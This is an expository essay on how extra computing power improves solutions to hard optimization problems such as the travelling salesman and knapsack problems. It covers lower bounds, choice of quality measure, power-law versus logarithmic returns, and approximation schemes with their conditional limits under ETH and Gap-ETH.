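# How solution quality on hard problems scales with extra computing power

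## Hard problems, approximate solutions and computing power

Routing delivery vans, scheduling machines in a factory and packing goods into containers are optimization problems, in which the aim is to find the best of an enormous number of solutions. For many of these problems, no known method reliably finds the best solution to large cases in reasonable time, so firms settle for good but imperfect ones. A computer that searches for longer usually finds a better solution. The size of the improvement is an empirical and mathematical question, and it determines how much a faster computer is worth to its owner.

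Suppose a delivery firm has one night to plan tomorrow's route through a fixed list of stops. A rival has the same list and software but twice the computing power. How much shorter is the rival's route?

*Compute* is the number of elementary operations spent on a problem. For a given program on a given machine, it is proportional to running time, so doubling compute means planning for two nights instead of one. An *instance* is one case of a problem, here the firm's list of stops and the distances between them. A *quality-compute curve* plots the quality of the best route found against the compute spent. The firm wants to know the *return to a doubling*, which is the change in a stated measure of quality when compute doubles on the same instance.

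### The travelling salesman problem

The firm's task is a version of the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every place on a list once, given the distance between each pair of places.

As stops are added, the number of possible round trips quickly becomes too large to check them all. With n stops there are (n−1)!/2 round trips, which is 12 for five stops, 181,440 for ten and about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ for 22. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for a laptop that checks every trip at some 800 million a second, but nobody solves the problem that way. A textbook method that stores the best partial route through each subset of stops needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or about two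 billion for 22 cities, which takes seconds. With much more refined tools, the mathematician William Cook and three colleagues found the shortest walking route through all 81,998 bars, for which the number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. They also proved that no reordering of the stops would save even one second of the estimated walking time.

Computer scientists classify methods by how running time grows with the size n of the instance. A *polynomial-time* method takes fewer steps than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An *exponential-time* method takes a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ, doubling with each added element. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The TSP is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method that solved every instance of it would yield one for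 all those other problems.

Most specialists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded that result as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), states that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the task of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Many theorems about how much computing time greater accuracy requires assume ETH. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. The next day, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026)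 pointed out that a refutation would not establish that P equals NP. Anthropic also made a claim against the hypothesis, and on 7 November *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that specialists had yet to settle the matter.

Someone planning delivery routes can probably ignore whether OpenAI's proof is correct. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, takes no position on that question, but calculates from the proof's parameters that the new algorithm would start to differ from plain exhaustive search only on problems with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory could hold.

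### Larger instances and better solutions

Extra compute can let a method solve larger instances exactly or find better solutions to instances of the same size. People discussing hard problems often confuse these two benefits.

How much larger a problem a faster machine can solve depends on how quickly the method's step count grows with problem size. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps and a firm can handle at most 40 stops overnight, a machine twice as fast can handle 41, since 2⁴¹ is twice 2⁴⁰. A machine a thousand times as fast adds about ten stops. A method that takes n³ steps gains much more, with each doubling of speed raising the feasible size by 26 percent. Exhaustive checking gains less than either, because going from 22 stops to 23 multiplies the work by 22, so doubling the speed is not enough to add even one stop.

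Extra compute can be useful on a problem even if the problem is NP-hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI* rebuts an argument against rapid AI progress that assumes otherwise: if agents can solve a task only at small sizes, the best agent will solve only slightly larger cases than the rest. Even if this is true of size, the delivery firm has a fixed list of 40 stops and wants a shorter route through them. Growth rates also leave out constant factors by design, as the essay stresses, and a factor of two is a constant factor. We therefore can't tell from NP-hardness alone how the firm will compare with its rival.

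The Korean computation shows how far apart the two kinds of gain can be. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the route-finding program LKH, had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour of receiving the data. The next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, made by merging 47 tours from LKH. The improvement was 0.09 percent, or a little under four hours off a walk of 178 days. Months later the team proved that the second tour was optimal. The exact solution, including the proof, took about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors. The computation after Helsgaun's second day gave no benefit to someone who only wanted to walk the route, because he had already found the shortest one.

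Helsgaun's one-day improvement also does not cleanly measure how much extra computing power improves a solution. Merging 47 tours is a different procedure from producing one, and the account omits the number of operations behind each result.

### Stating a gap without knowing the optimum

The *gap* of a solution is the percentage by which it is worse than the optimum, or than a proven bound on the optimum. The bound matters most in practice, because the optimum is usually unknown on large instances. One can often still compute a *lower bound*, a length that no route can beat.

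For example, suppose a firm has six stops, three in each of two towns. Stops in the same town are 1 km apart, and any stop in one town is 50 km from any stop in the other. Every round trip uses exactly two links at each stop, so it has six links. It must also leave each town and come back, so at least two links are 50 km long. Without this second requirement, the links could total just 6 km, but they would form two separate loops, one per town. The other four links are at least 1 km each. This proves, without listing the routes, that none is shorter than 104 km, so a driver who finds a 104 km route can stop looking for a better one.

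Cook's team uses the same two kinds of rule, along with many more, on instances with tens of thousands of stops. The team relies on linear programming, a fast way to minimize a quantity, here total length, subject to simple equations and inequalities. The program may give a link a fractional value, such as one half, instead of including or omitting it entirely. Every real tour obeys the rules, so the program's minimum is no greater than the length of the shortest tour. Adding rules removes fractional solutions and raises this lower bound. If the bound stalls below the length of the best known tour, the search splits the tours into those that use a particular link and those that do not, and bounds each group separately. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues trace the approach to a 1954 paper by Dantzig and others, who found a tour of 49 American cities and proved it was the shortest with a lower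 bound equal to its length.

A lower bound limits how much a tour can be shortened. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* keeps the records for a single instance of 1,904,711 places around the globe. The best tour, from October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres long, and the best lower bound, from 2007, is 7,512,218,268 metres. Nobody knows the optimum, but more computing power could shorten the tour by at most about 3,538 km, a gap of 0.0471 percent relative to the bound.

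The delivery firm can likewise use its own gap as a ceiling on the rival's advantage. If the firm's route is 102 km and the proven lower bound is 100 km, the rival's route can be at most 2 km shorter, however much compute it uses. If the rival uses twice the compute and finds a 101.5 km route, the gain from doubling is half a kilometre, or half a percentage point of gap.

The gap between a tour and a lower bound can also overstate how far the tour is from optimal, because the bound may be below the optimal length. In *1,331,906,450 Stars*, Applegate, Cook and Helsgaun report a tour through 1.33 billion stars that is less than 0.4 percent longer than their lower bound. They attribute most of that gap to the bound and think the tour is much better than the figure suggests.

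In theory, the bound could be much further off. For the basic linear program, which has only the two kinds of rule from the two-town example, some instances have a shortest tour about 4/3 times as long as the bound, so a perfect route would appear to have a gap of about 33 percent. Mathematicians have conjectured that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026), in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*, give the best proven limit as 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶, barely below the 1.5 that stood for 40 years.

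### Guarantees for the worst case and results on ordinary instances

Theorists usually judge a method by its *approximation ratio*, the largest factor by which its solution can miss the optimum on any instance. For the TSP, the well-known guarantees assume that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. According to *Constant-Factor Approximations for the Biased Traveling Salesman Problem and Its Path Variant* (2026), 3/2 remained the best ratio for several decades, until theorists lowered it to just under 3/2 − 10⁻³⁶ and later to just under 3/2 − 10⁻³⁴. If the shortest route is 100 km, the old ratio guarantees a route of at most 150 km, and the newest one lowers that limit by a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

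A *heuristic* is a method that usually finds good solutions but carries no useful worst-case guarantee. LKH is one, and its tours have repeatedly come within a small fraction of a percent of the optimum on instances with tens of thousands to millions of stops. There is no contradiction with the 50 percent above. An approximation ratio covers every instance anyone could construct, including ones designed to defeat the algorithm, whereas a measured gap belongs to one route on one instance. Nor does a fixed ratio give any return to a doubling. The algorithm behind it runs to its end and stops, and a faster machine merely reaches the same route sooner. (Approximation schemes, which let the user choose the error and pay for accuracy in running time, are the exception.)

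Ordinary instances can be surprisingly easy to solve exactly. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* includes an optimal hiking route over 383 mountain peaks that took 0.88 seconds to compute on a desktop computer. But success on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee success on others. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) remark in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that programs often solve satisfiability problems, the family that includes 3-SAT, very efficiently in practice, but that some practical instances still take the same programs exponential time. For the delivery firm, last month's lists of stops are a better guide to tomorrow's route than the 3/2 theorem, as long as tomorrow's list resembles them.

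### Faster machines and better algorithms

The rival in the example runs the same software as the firm. In historical comparisons the software is rarely the same, so it is easy to mistake gains from ideas for gains from hardware.

Before the Korean tour, the largest road-map instance with a proven solution was a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, which Cook's group finished in 2021 after roughly 97 years of processor time. The Korean instance has 42 percent more stops but took less than half as much processor time. Most of this improvement seems to come from a change of method. The team put much more work into each subproblem and into choosing where to split the search, and it needed 2,121 subproblems, compared with 386,025 for the Dutch instance. Cook raises the possibility that the new approach worked well on this example just by luck, since computations of this size take too long to repeat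 often enough to find out.

Improvements on a single instance can have mixed causes as well. Between October 2017 and October 2019, Cook and Helsgaun produced shorter and shorter tours through about two million stars. The University of Waterloo attributes the progress to a range of search techniques and increasing computing power. Its *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) puts the final tour within 0.00074 percent of the shortest possible. Because the techniques changed along with the machines, a plot of the weekly tour lengths against time could not alone show how much doubling the compute would have improved the tour with the techniques held fixed.

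The first step in estimating the rival's advantage is therefore to choose a measure of quality. The next steps are to establish what theory guarantees or rules out, examine curves measured on real instances, including those for repeated attempts and for games and prediction, and then separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. These steps should come before converting a shorter route into money or a competitive edge and asking what the same reasoning implies for a faster AI.

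## Choosing the measure of quality

Whether returns to extra compute are *linear*, *sublinear* or *superlinear* depends on the measure of quality. The same results can be sublinear in one measure and superlinear in another, so we need to choose the measure before using these terms.

Suppose quality is proportional to compute^b, for a fixed exponent b. Doubling compute then multiplies quality by 2^b. Returns are linear if b = 1, sublinear if b is between 0 and 1, and superlinear if b is greater than 1. For example, doubling compute multiplies quality by about 1.41 if b = 1/2, by 2 if b = 1, and by 4 if b = 2.

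Returns are *logarithmic* if each doubling of computing power adds a constant amount to quality, as when quality goes from 10 to 13 to 16 over two doublings. Quality then eventually grows more slowly than under any power law with a positive exponent b, because the constant addition becomes an ever smaller share of the total.

### One curve, several readings

In this invented example, the delivery firm's shortest possible route is 100 km. One night of computing gives a route of 104 km, and the 4 km gap shrinks with more computing, in proportion to compute^(−1/2).

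| Compute (nights) | Route (km) | Gap | Precision (1/gap) | Correct digits | Gap under 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.00 | 4.00% | 25.0 | 1.40 | no |
| 2 | 102.83 | 2.83% | 35.4 | 1.55 | yes |
| 4 | 102.00 | 2.00% | 50.0 | 1.70 | yes |
| 8 | 101.41 | 1.41% | 70.7 | 1.85 | yes |
| 16 | 101.00 | 1.00% | 100.0 | 2.00 | yes |

The first doubling of compute reduces the firm's total driving cost by about 1.1 percent. If the firm measures quality as deliveries per kilometre, quality scales with an exponent of only about 0.016, which shrinks with each further doubling. The gap, however, falls by 29 percent, and precision rises from 25 to 35.4, which is sublinear scaling with b = 1/2. If a client accepts only routes within 3 percent of the optimum, the doubling is enough for the firm to meet that requirement, and more compute has no further value to that client.

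The column of correct digits follows a convention from research on optimization software. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (Fasano, Piermarini and Roma, 2026) describes dividing the remaining error by the starting point's error and reading the base-10 logarithm as a number of digits. The table assumes a starting route of 200 km, so an excess of 4 km is 0.04 of the original excess, or 1.4 digits. A starting route of 150 km would give 1.1 digits for the same answer. Each doubling adds 0.15 digits from either start, so the returns are logarithmic by this measure.

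Profit can even grow superlinearly over the same doubling of compute. If the firm's fee for the round equals the cost of driving 105 km, its profit is worth 1 km of driving after one night of computing and 2.17 km after two, which is more than double. The next doubling, to four nights, raises the profit only to 3 km, so growth is sublinear again.

### Why convex problems are different

Some optimization problems give far larger returns than the invented curve. A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, explains that such functions are easy to minimize because any point that is lower than all its neighbours is the lowest point of the whole function. A program can therefore repeatedly calculate the slope and step downhill without any risk of settling at a low point that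 isn't the lowest.

On bowl-shaped (convex) functions, how fast the error shrinks depends on the function's smoothness and the method used. Bubeck lists guarantees that the error after t steps shrinks like 1/√t for functions that may have kinks, like 1/t for ordinary downhill steps on smooth functions, and like 1/t² for an accelerated version of those steps. If every step takes the same amount of compute, precision grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 1/2, 1 and 2, respectively.

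If the function is smooth and curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, the guarantee is better than any power law. Each step multiplies the error by a constant factor r below 1, so the error after t steps is r^t of the starting error. After 2t steps it is r^(2t), the square of r^t. Doubling the compute therefore squares the error, measured as a fraction of the starting error, and doubles the number of correct digits. An error of 4 percent becomes 0.16 percent, and another doubling reduces it to 0.000256 percent. On the invented curve, getting from 4 percent to 0.16 percent takes 625 times the compute.

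For a recent method of this kind, Bello-Cruz (2026) proves in *The Method of Ellipcenters for Strongly Convex Functions* that each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − μ²/L², where μ and L are lower and upper limits on the function's curvature. If L is ten times μ, this bound is 0.99, so about 320 steps guarantee an error of at most 4 percent of the starting error, and about 640 steps guarantee at most 0.16 percent.

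Specialists use "linear" and "sublinear" differently from this report. As Bubeck notes, they call a rate *linear* when the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, because each error is a fixed multiple of the one before it, even though the error falls exponentially fast. They call anything slower sublinear. A method with error 1/t² therefore converges "sublinearly" in their terms, but its precision quadruples with each doubling of compute, which is superlinear in the sense used here.

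These rates do not carry over to NP-hard problems, because a series of small improvements can stop short of the best solution. Suppose a container holds 10 tonnes, the available crates weigh 6, 5 and 5 tonnes, and the aim is to load as much weight as possible. Once the 6-tonne crate is in, adding another crate exceeds the limit, and swapping the 6-tonne crate for a 5-tonne one makes the load lighter. A program that makes only single additions or swaps that increase the load therefore stops at 6 tonnes, although the two 5-tonne crates would fill the container.

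A cleverer program might escape this dead end, but unless P = NP, no program can guarantee that every polynomial-time step will halve its route's excess length on every TSP instance. Suppose that all distances are whole kilometres and that a program starts with a route a million kilometres longer than the optimum. If each step halved the excess, 20 steps would bring it below 1 km. The route would then be optimal, because route lengths are whole numbers. The number of steps grows only with the number of digits in the distances, so if each step took polynomial time, the program would solve the TSP exactly in polynomial time and P would equal NP. A heuristic may still improve very quickly on a particular instance for a while.

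Convex methods help with part of the TSP, because the linear programs that give its lower bounds are convex. A computer can solve these programs to many digits, but the extra digits only give the same bound more precisely. If a program's solution uses half of one link and half of another, solving it more accurately will not turn that solution into a route.

### Telling a power law from a logarithm

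In practice, the firm has to guess the shape of the curve from a few measurements of route length at different amounts of compute.

The standard check is to plot the data twice, once with both axes logarithmic (a log-log plot) and once with only the compute axis logarithmic (a semi-log plot). If the gap follows a power law, its logarithm falls by the same amount with every doubling of compute, so the points lie on a straight line on the log-log plot, and the slope gives the exponent. If returns are logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line on the semi-log plot. The invented curve is straight on the log-log plot but flattens on the semi-log plot, because successive doublings reduce the gap by 1.17, 0.83, 0.59 and 0.41 percentage points.

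With little data, the two plots look alike. Suppose the firm has measured gaps of 4, 2.83 and 2 percent at one, two and four nights. A logarithmic curve through the first and last points predicts 3 percent at two nights, 0.17 points above the measurement. If results vary by that much from one run to the next, the firm cannot tell which curve is right. The predictions differ much more for longer runs. On the logarithmic curve, the gap shrinks by one point each time the computing time doubles, so it reaches zero at 16 nights, and at 32 nights the curve predicts a route 1 percent shorter than the shortest possible route. The power law predicts gaps of 1 percent and 0.71 percent for the same two run lengths.

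The impossible prediction illustrates why quality with a ceiling must eventually flatten on an absolute scale. The firm's first route is only 4 km longer than the optimum, so if each doubling saved at least 100 metres, no savings would be left after at most 40 doublings. A flattening plot of route length is therefore no evidence that the program has stopped making progress. Precision has no such ceiling, and on the invented curve it keeps growing by 41 percent per doubling. On a real list of stops, this growth must also end, because there are finitely many routes and the program eventually finds the best one.

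A wide range of compute does not always settle the matter either. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted both forms to historical data on weather prediction, protein folding, oil exploration and two board games. They conclude that linear improvements in these fields take exponential increases in compute, which means logarithmic returns. For three-day temperature forecasts, the logarithmic form accounts for 94 percent of the variation and the power law for 92 percent. For protein folding the figures are 87 and 88 percent, from just five data points. (The comparison is loose anyway, since one figure refers to variation in the score and the other to variation in its logarithm.)

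The computing power used for weather forecasts grew enormously over the period, but the average error only fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. When a quantity changes by less than a factor of two, its logarithm is close to a straight-line function of the quantity itself, so if either a logarithmic fit or a power law matches the data, the other nearly will too. Telling them apart requires a wide range of quality as well as a wide range of compute. The choice affects predictions of future error. Starting from 3.0 degrees, nine more tenfold increases in compute would bring the error to roughly zero under the logarithmic fit and to about 1.4 degrees under the power law.

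A very good fit can mislead in the same way when the compute goes into training a model instead of solving one instance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tracked the test scores of language models during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They fitted a logarithmic curve and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling to the first 200 training steps. Both fits accounted for over 99 percent of the variation on average, and the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. When the model was trained on mathematics alone, its scores stayed closer to the logarithmic curve. When the same starting model was trained on a mixture of mathematics and programming, its scores levelled off, and the logarithmic curve increasingly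 overestimated them.

Fitting a power law also requires a value for the floor, the level that the error approaches but never goes below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that scaling laws for language models, which relate prediction error to compute, often have the form floor + A × compute^(−α). *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) points out that the log-log line is straight only after one subtracts the floor. The firm's route length has the same form, 100 + 4 × compute^(−1/2). Its floor of 100 is the length of the optimal route, which the firm usually does not know.

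An error in the assumed optimum distorts the estimated exponent. If the firm uses a lower bound of 98 km in place of the optimum, its estimate of b is 0.31 from the first doubling and 0.19 from the fourth, although the true exponent is 0.5 throughout. If it instead uses the best route anyone has found so far, say 101 km, the estimate from the first doubling is 0.71. Fasano and colleagues mention the best known solution as the usual substitute when the optimum is unavailable. This substitute is reasonable for ranking programs on the same instance but risky for estimating an exponent, especially near the end of the curve, where a small error in the assumed optimum is a large share of the remaining gap.

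Even with the right floor, the exponent may change along the curve. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the log-log slope for language models depends on the range of compute examined. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) handles this by adding two power laws. In an invented example, the gap is 3/C + 1/√C percent, where C is compute. The gap is 4 percent at C = 1, and the first doubling of compute gives an exponent of 0.86. At C = 1,000, the first term contributes little and the exponent is 0.54. A forecast from the first doubling would put the gap at that point at about a third of its true size. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) suggests that something similar may happen in language model training, which would justify the common practice of leaving the smallest runs out of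 a fit.

### Choosing by the consequences

A sensible rule is to use the measure that is roughly proportional to the consequences, so that twice the improvement is worth about twice as much. If the firm pays for fuel and drivers by the kilometre, it should count kilometres. The first doubling saves it 1.17 km per round and the second 0.83 km, and the 29 percent fall in the gap doesn't matter separately. For the client with the 3 percent limit, the useful measure is the share of nights on which the route meets that limit. Precision suits, for example, a navigation system that has to distinguish neighbouring positions on a track, because halving its error doubles the number of positions it can distinguish.

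It is best to choose the measure before looking at the results, because the improvement from the first doubling could truthfully be reported as 29 percent by someone selling faster computers or as 1.1 percent by someone arguing against the purchase. If a report includes the route lengths and specifies whether the gap is measured from the optimum, a lower bound or the best known route, readers can convert the result into whichever measure they prefer.

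## Reading the gain from an approximation scheme

For some problems, the firm can work out the gain from doubling its computing power on paper, before running any program. An *approximation scheme* is an algorithm that takes an instance and an error ε the user chooses, and guarantees a solution within that error. With ε = 0.01, the route is at most 1 percent longer than the shortest one. Theorists give a formula T(ε) for the maximum number of steps the scheme needs. The firm knows how many steps its computers can run, so it sets T(ε) equal to that number and solves for ε.

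Suppose the scheme takes T(ε) = 1,000/ε² steps. With 10 million steps, 1/ε² is 10,000 and ε is 1 percent. With 20 million, 1/ε² is 20,000 and ε is 0.71 percent. More generally, if T is proportional to (1/ε)^k, doubling the steps divides ε by 2^(1/k), and precision grows as compute^(1/k). For formulas of this type, the constant in front (here 1,000) cancels, so the firm can calculate the return without knowing it.

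Theorists sort schemes by how the running time depends on the instance size n and on ε. In a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS), the time is polynomial in n for each fixed ε, but the power of n may rise as ε shrinks, as in n^(1/ε). A scheme is *efficient* (an EPTAS) if the power of n is the same for every ε, as in 2^(1/ε) × n. It is *fully polynomial* (an FPTAS) if the time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε, as in n³/ε. Many NP-hard problems have no approximation scheme unless P = NP.

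### Knapsack: rounding the profits

In the knapsack problem, a firm has n crates, each with a weight and a profit, and wants the most profitable load that stays within a container's weight limit.

An exact method considers the crates one at a time and keeps a table of the smallest weight that achieves each possible total profit. Suppose the next crate is worth 30 euros. For a total of 100 euros, the program compares the current entry with the entry for 70 euros plus the new crate's weight, and keeps the lighter of the two. After the last crate, the answer is the largest profit whose weight is within the limit. Building an answer from stored answers to smaller problems in this way is called *dynamic programming*. With n crates worth at most p each, the total profit is at most n × p, so updating the table once per crate takes about n² × p steps. This becomes slow when p is large, because adding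 a zero to every price makes the table ten times as long, although the input grows by only one digit per crate.

The textbook scheme shortens the table by rounding every profit down to a multiple of K = ε × p/n. Each crate is then worth at most n/ε units of K, so the method takes about n² × n/ε = n³/ε steps. Each crate loses less than K, and a load has at most n crates, so rounding lowers any load's value by less than n × K = ε × p. If every crate fits in the container on its own, the best load is worth at least p, so the scheme loses less than a fraction ε of the optimum.

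With ten crates worth up to 1,000 euros each and ε = 10 percent, K is 10 euros, and the program takes about 10,000 steps. Rounding to 5 euros doubles the length of the table and halves the guaranteed error, so the guaranteed error is inversely proportional to compute.

### A worse exponent and a faster algorithm

Two papers, *A Nearly Quadratic-Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (2023) and Mao's *(1−ε)-Approximation of Knapsack in Nearly Quadratic Time* (2023), independently give algorithms that run in about n + 1/ε² time, ignoring logarithmic factors. Once the 1/ε² term dominates, doubling the running time cuts the error by only 29 percent, compared with 50 percent for the textbook scheme.

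The newer algorithms are nevertheless far faster at any accuracy a firm would want. For 1,000 crates and ε = 1 percent, the textbook formula gives 10¹¹ steps and the newer one about 10⁴. With 10¹¹ steps, the newer formula gives an error of 0.0003 percent. The two formulas give the same number of steps only at an error of one part in a billion, and those 10¹⁸ steps would take about 30 years at a billion steps per second. The return to a doubling describes how quickly a method improves from its current error, and a wasteful method has more room to improve. A buyer comparing two programs needs to know both the exponent and the error each program reaches within the budget.

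For a while, 2 also looked like the best possible exponent. The argument relied on (min,+)-convolution, an operation that combines two lists. Suppose each list covers the crates in one of two warehouses and gives the smallest weight that earns each profit. The convolution gives the smallest weight that earns each profit from both warehouses together. Trying every pair of entries takes m² steps for lists of length m, and theorists conjectured that no method can do it in m^(2−δ) steps for any fixed δ above zero. According to both 2023 papers, if this conjecture is true, no knapsack scheme can run in time (n + 1/ε)^(2−δ).

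The conjecture was disproved in October 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude that takes about n^1.9992 steps, instead of n², to decide whether any three of n numbers sum to zero. *3SUM Made Simpler* (2026) soon lowered the exponent to 1.965 with a simpler method. Other researchers extended the speedup to convolution, and Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*, used it to build a knapsack scheme that runs in time n + (1/ε)^1.981.

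Chen and colleagues also list the main knapsack schemes since 1975. Each runs in time of the form n + (1/ε)^k, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The last two columns below depend only on k.

| Year | k | Fall in ε from a doubling | (1/ε)^k at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4 | 15.9% | 100,000,000 |
| 2004 | 3 | 20.6% | 1,000,000 |
| 2018 | 2.4 | 25.1% | 63,000 |
| 2019 | 2.25 | 26.5% | 32,000 |
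| 2023 | 2.2 | 27.0% | 25,000 |
| 2023 | 2 | 29.3% | 10,000 |
| 2026 | 1.981 | 29.5% | 9,200 |

Refuting the conjecture added about 0.2 percentage points to the gain from doubling computing power. At ε = 1 percent, the formulas also give an 8 percent saving in steps, but they leave out logarithmic factors that could easily cancel it.

The exponent also depends on what counts as an error. The schemes in the table never exceed the weight limit, but *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time* (2025) lets the load exceed it by a fraction ε. Chen and colleagues note that this lowers k to 1.75, so doubling the computing power cuts ε by 33 percent. A firm whose weight limit is a legal maximum can't use this scheme.

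### Planar graphs: cutting the map into layers

Many problems have schemes whose running time is exponential in 1/ε, and extra computing power improves their solutions much less. Suppose a chain wants to open shops in as many districts as possible, with no two shops in neighbouring districts. If we draw a dot for each district and a line between neighbours, we get a *planar* graph, one that can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. Finding the largest set of dots with no lines between them is the *independent set* problem, which is NP-hard even on planar graphs.

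Brenda Baker's scheme starts from any district and labels each district with the smallest number of borders one must cross to reach it from there. The labels of neighbouring districts differ by at most one. For an error of 10 percent, the program discards every tenth layer, for example the districts labelled 0, 10, 20 and so on. The remaining districts form bands nine layers deep, and no district in one band borders a district in another, so the program can solve each band separately and combine the results.

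There are ten ways to choose which layers to discard, and each shop in the best solution is discarded in exactly one of them. So at least one choice removes no more than a tenth of the best solution. The program tries all ten and keeps the best result.

Solving a band exactly is practical because the band is shallow, so the program can divide it along cuts that pass through few districts. For every combination of open and closed shops along a cut, it stores the best solution on each side. A smaller ε requires deeper bands. Each extra layer adds a few districts to a cut and multiplies the number of combinations by a constant, so the time is exponential in 1/ε. *New Tools and Connections for Exponential-time Approximation* (Bansal, Chalermsook and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof by Dániel Marx that, if ETH holds, no scheme for this problem can replace 1/ε in the exponent with (1/ε)^(1−δ) for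 any fixed δ above zero.

If the running time is 2^(1/ε), each doubling of compute adds 1 to 1/ε. A doubling at ε = 10 percent raises 1/ε from 10 to 11, so the error falls only to 9.1 percent. Halving the error to 5 percent takes 1,024 times the compute, and halving it again multiplies the compute by about another million.

### Delivery routes: a grid with few crossings

The delivery firm has an approximation scheme of this kind if its stops are points on a flat map and distances are measured in straight lines. This version of the problem is called the *Euclidean* TSP. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found the first schemes for it in the 1990s. *A Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP* (Kisfaludi-Bak, Nederlof and Węgrzycki, 2020) outlines Arora's scheme.

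The program moves each stop to the nearest point of a fine grid, which barely changes the length of the tour. It encloses the stops in a square, divides the square into four, and keeps dividing until the squares are tiny. It marks equally spaced points, called *portals*, along each side of each square, and considers only tours that cross each side at portals, at most about 1/ε times. Starting with the smallest squares, it stores the shortest set of paths through the stops inside a square for every way that a tour might enter and leave it. It then combines the results from four squares into results for the larger square that contains them.

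Restricting the tours in this way adds little to their length. If a good tour crosses a side too often, one can cut it there and reconnect the pieces with segments along the side, leaving at most two crossings. The added length is proportional to the length of the side, so it is large only on long sides. A badly placed grid might put a long side where the tour would cross it many times, so the program shifts the grid at random, which makes any given crossing unlikely to land on a long side.

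Most of the computing time comes from the number of ways a tour can cross a side. Arora's scheme chooses about 1/ε crossings from about (log n)/ε portals, for a total time of about n × (log n)^O(1/ε). (O(1/ε) means at most some constant times 1/ε.) Rao and Smith reduced this to (1/ε)^O(1/ε) × n log n in 1998. Kisfaludi-Bak and colleagues reached 2^O(1/ε) × n log n by letting the spacing of the portals depend on the tour. A side with k crossings gets about 1/(ε²k) portals, so crossings can be placed more precisely when there are fewer of them to combine. At ε = 10 percent, ignoring constants, a side with one crossing gets 100 portals, and a side with ten crossings gets 10.

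If we set all the constants to 1, doubling the computing time at ε = 10 percent lowers the error to 9.8 percent with Rao and Smith's formula and to 9.1 percent with the newer one. Mömke and Zhou (2024), in *A Linear Time Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP*, removed the factor of log n. This makes the algorithm faster on large instances but does not change how much a doubling lowers the error for a fixed list of stops.

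### Gap-ETH and the limit on better schemes

Kisfaludi-Bak and colleagues also proved that the exponent cannot grow more slowly than 1/ε unless a conjecture called the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH) is false. Gap-ETH concerns a task that looks easier than 3-SAT, because the program only has to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the conditions. If that fraction is 1 percent and a formula has 1,000 conditions, the program must tell whether the formula is satisfiable or every assignment violates at least ten conditions, and it may give any answer in the cases in between. *Approximation and Inapproximability of Non-Preemptive Dial-a-Ride* (2026) states Gap-ETH as the assumption that, for some fixed fraction and some constant τ above zero, no algorithm does this for all formulas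 with q conditions in about 2^(τq) steps. Because the task is no harder than 3-SAT, Gap-ETH is a stronger assumption than ETH, and it is false if ETH is false.

The gap makes it possible to turn a statement about formulas into one about approximate solutions. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (Bartlmae, 2026) gives such a proof for the related problem of connecting points by the shortest network when the network may branch anywhere. The proof starts from a matching problem of size m that inherits the hardness of the 3-SAT gap, and places points in the plane so that the length of the shortest network depends on the answer. In one case, the length is below a threshold of order m², and in the other it exceeds the threshold by an amount of order m. The relative difference is therefore of order 1/m, so a scheme with ε a little below that can tell the two cases apart. If the scheme's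 exponent grew more slowly than 1/ε, it would distinguish them in fewer steps than Gap-ETH allows.

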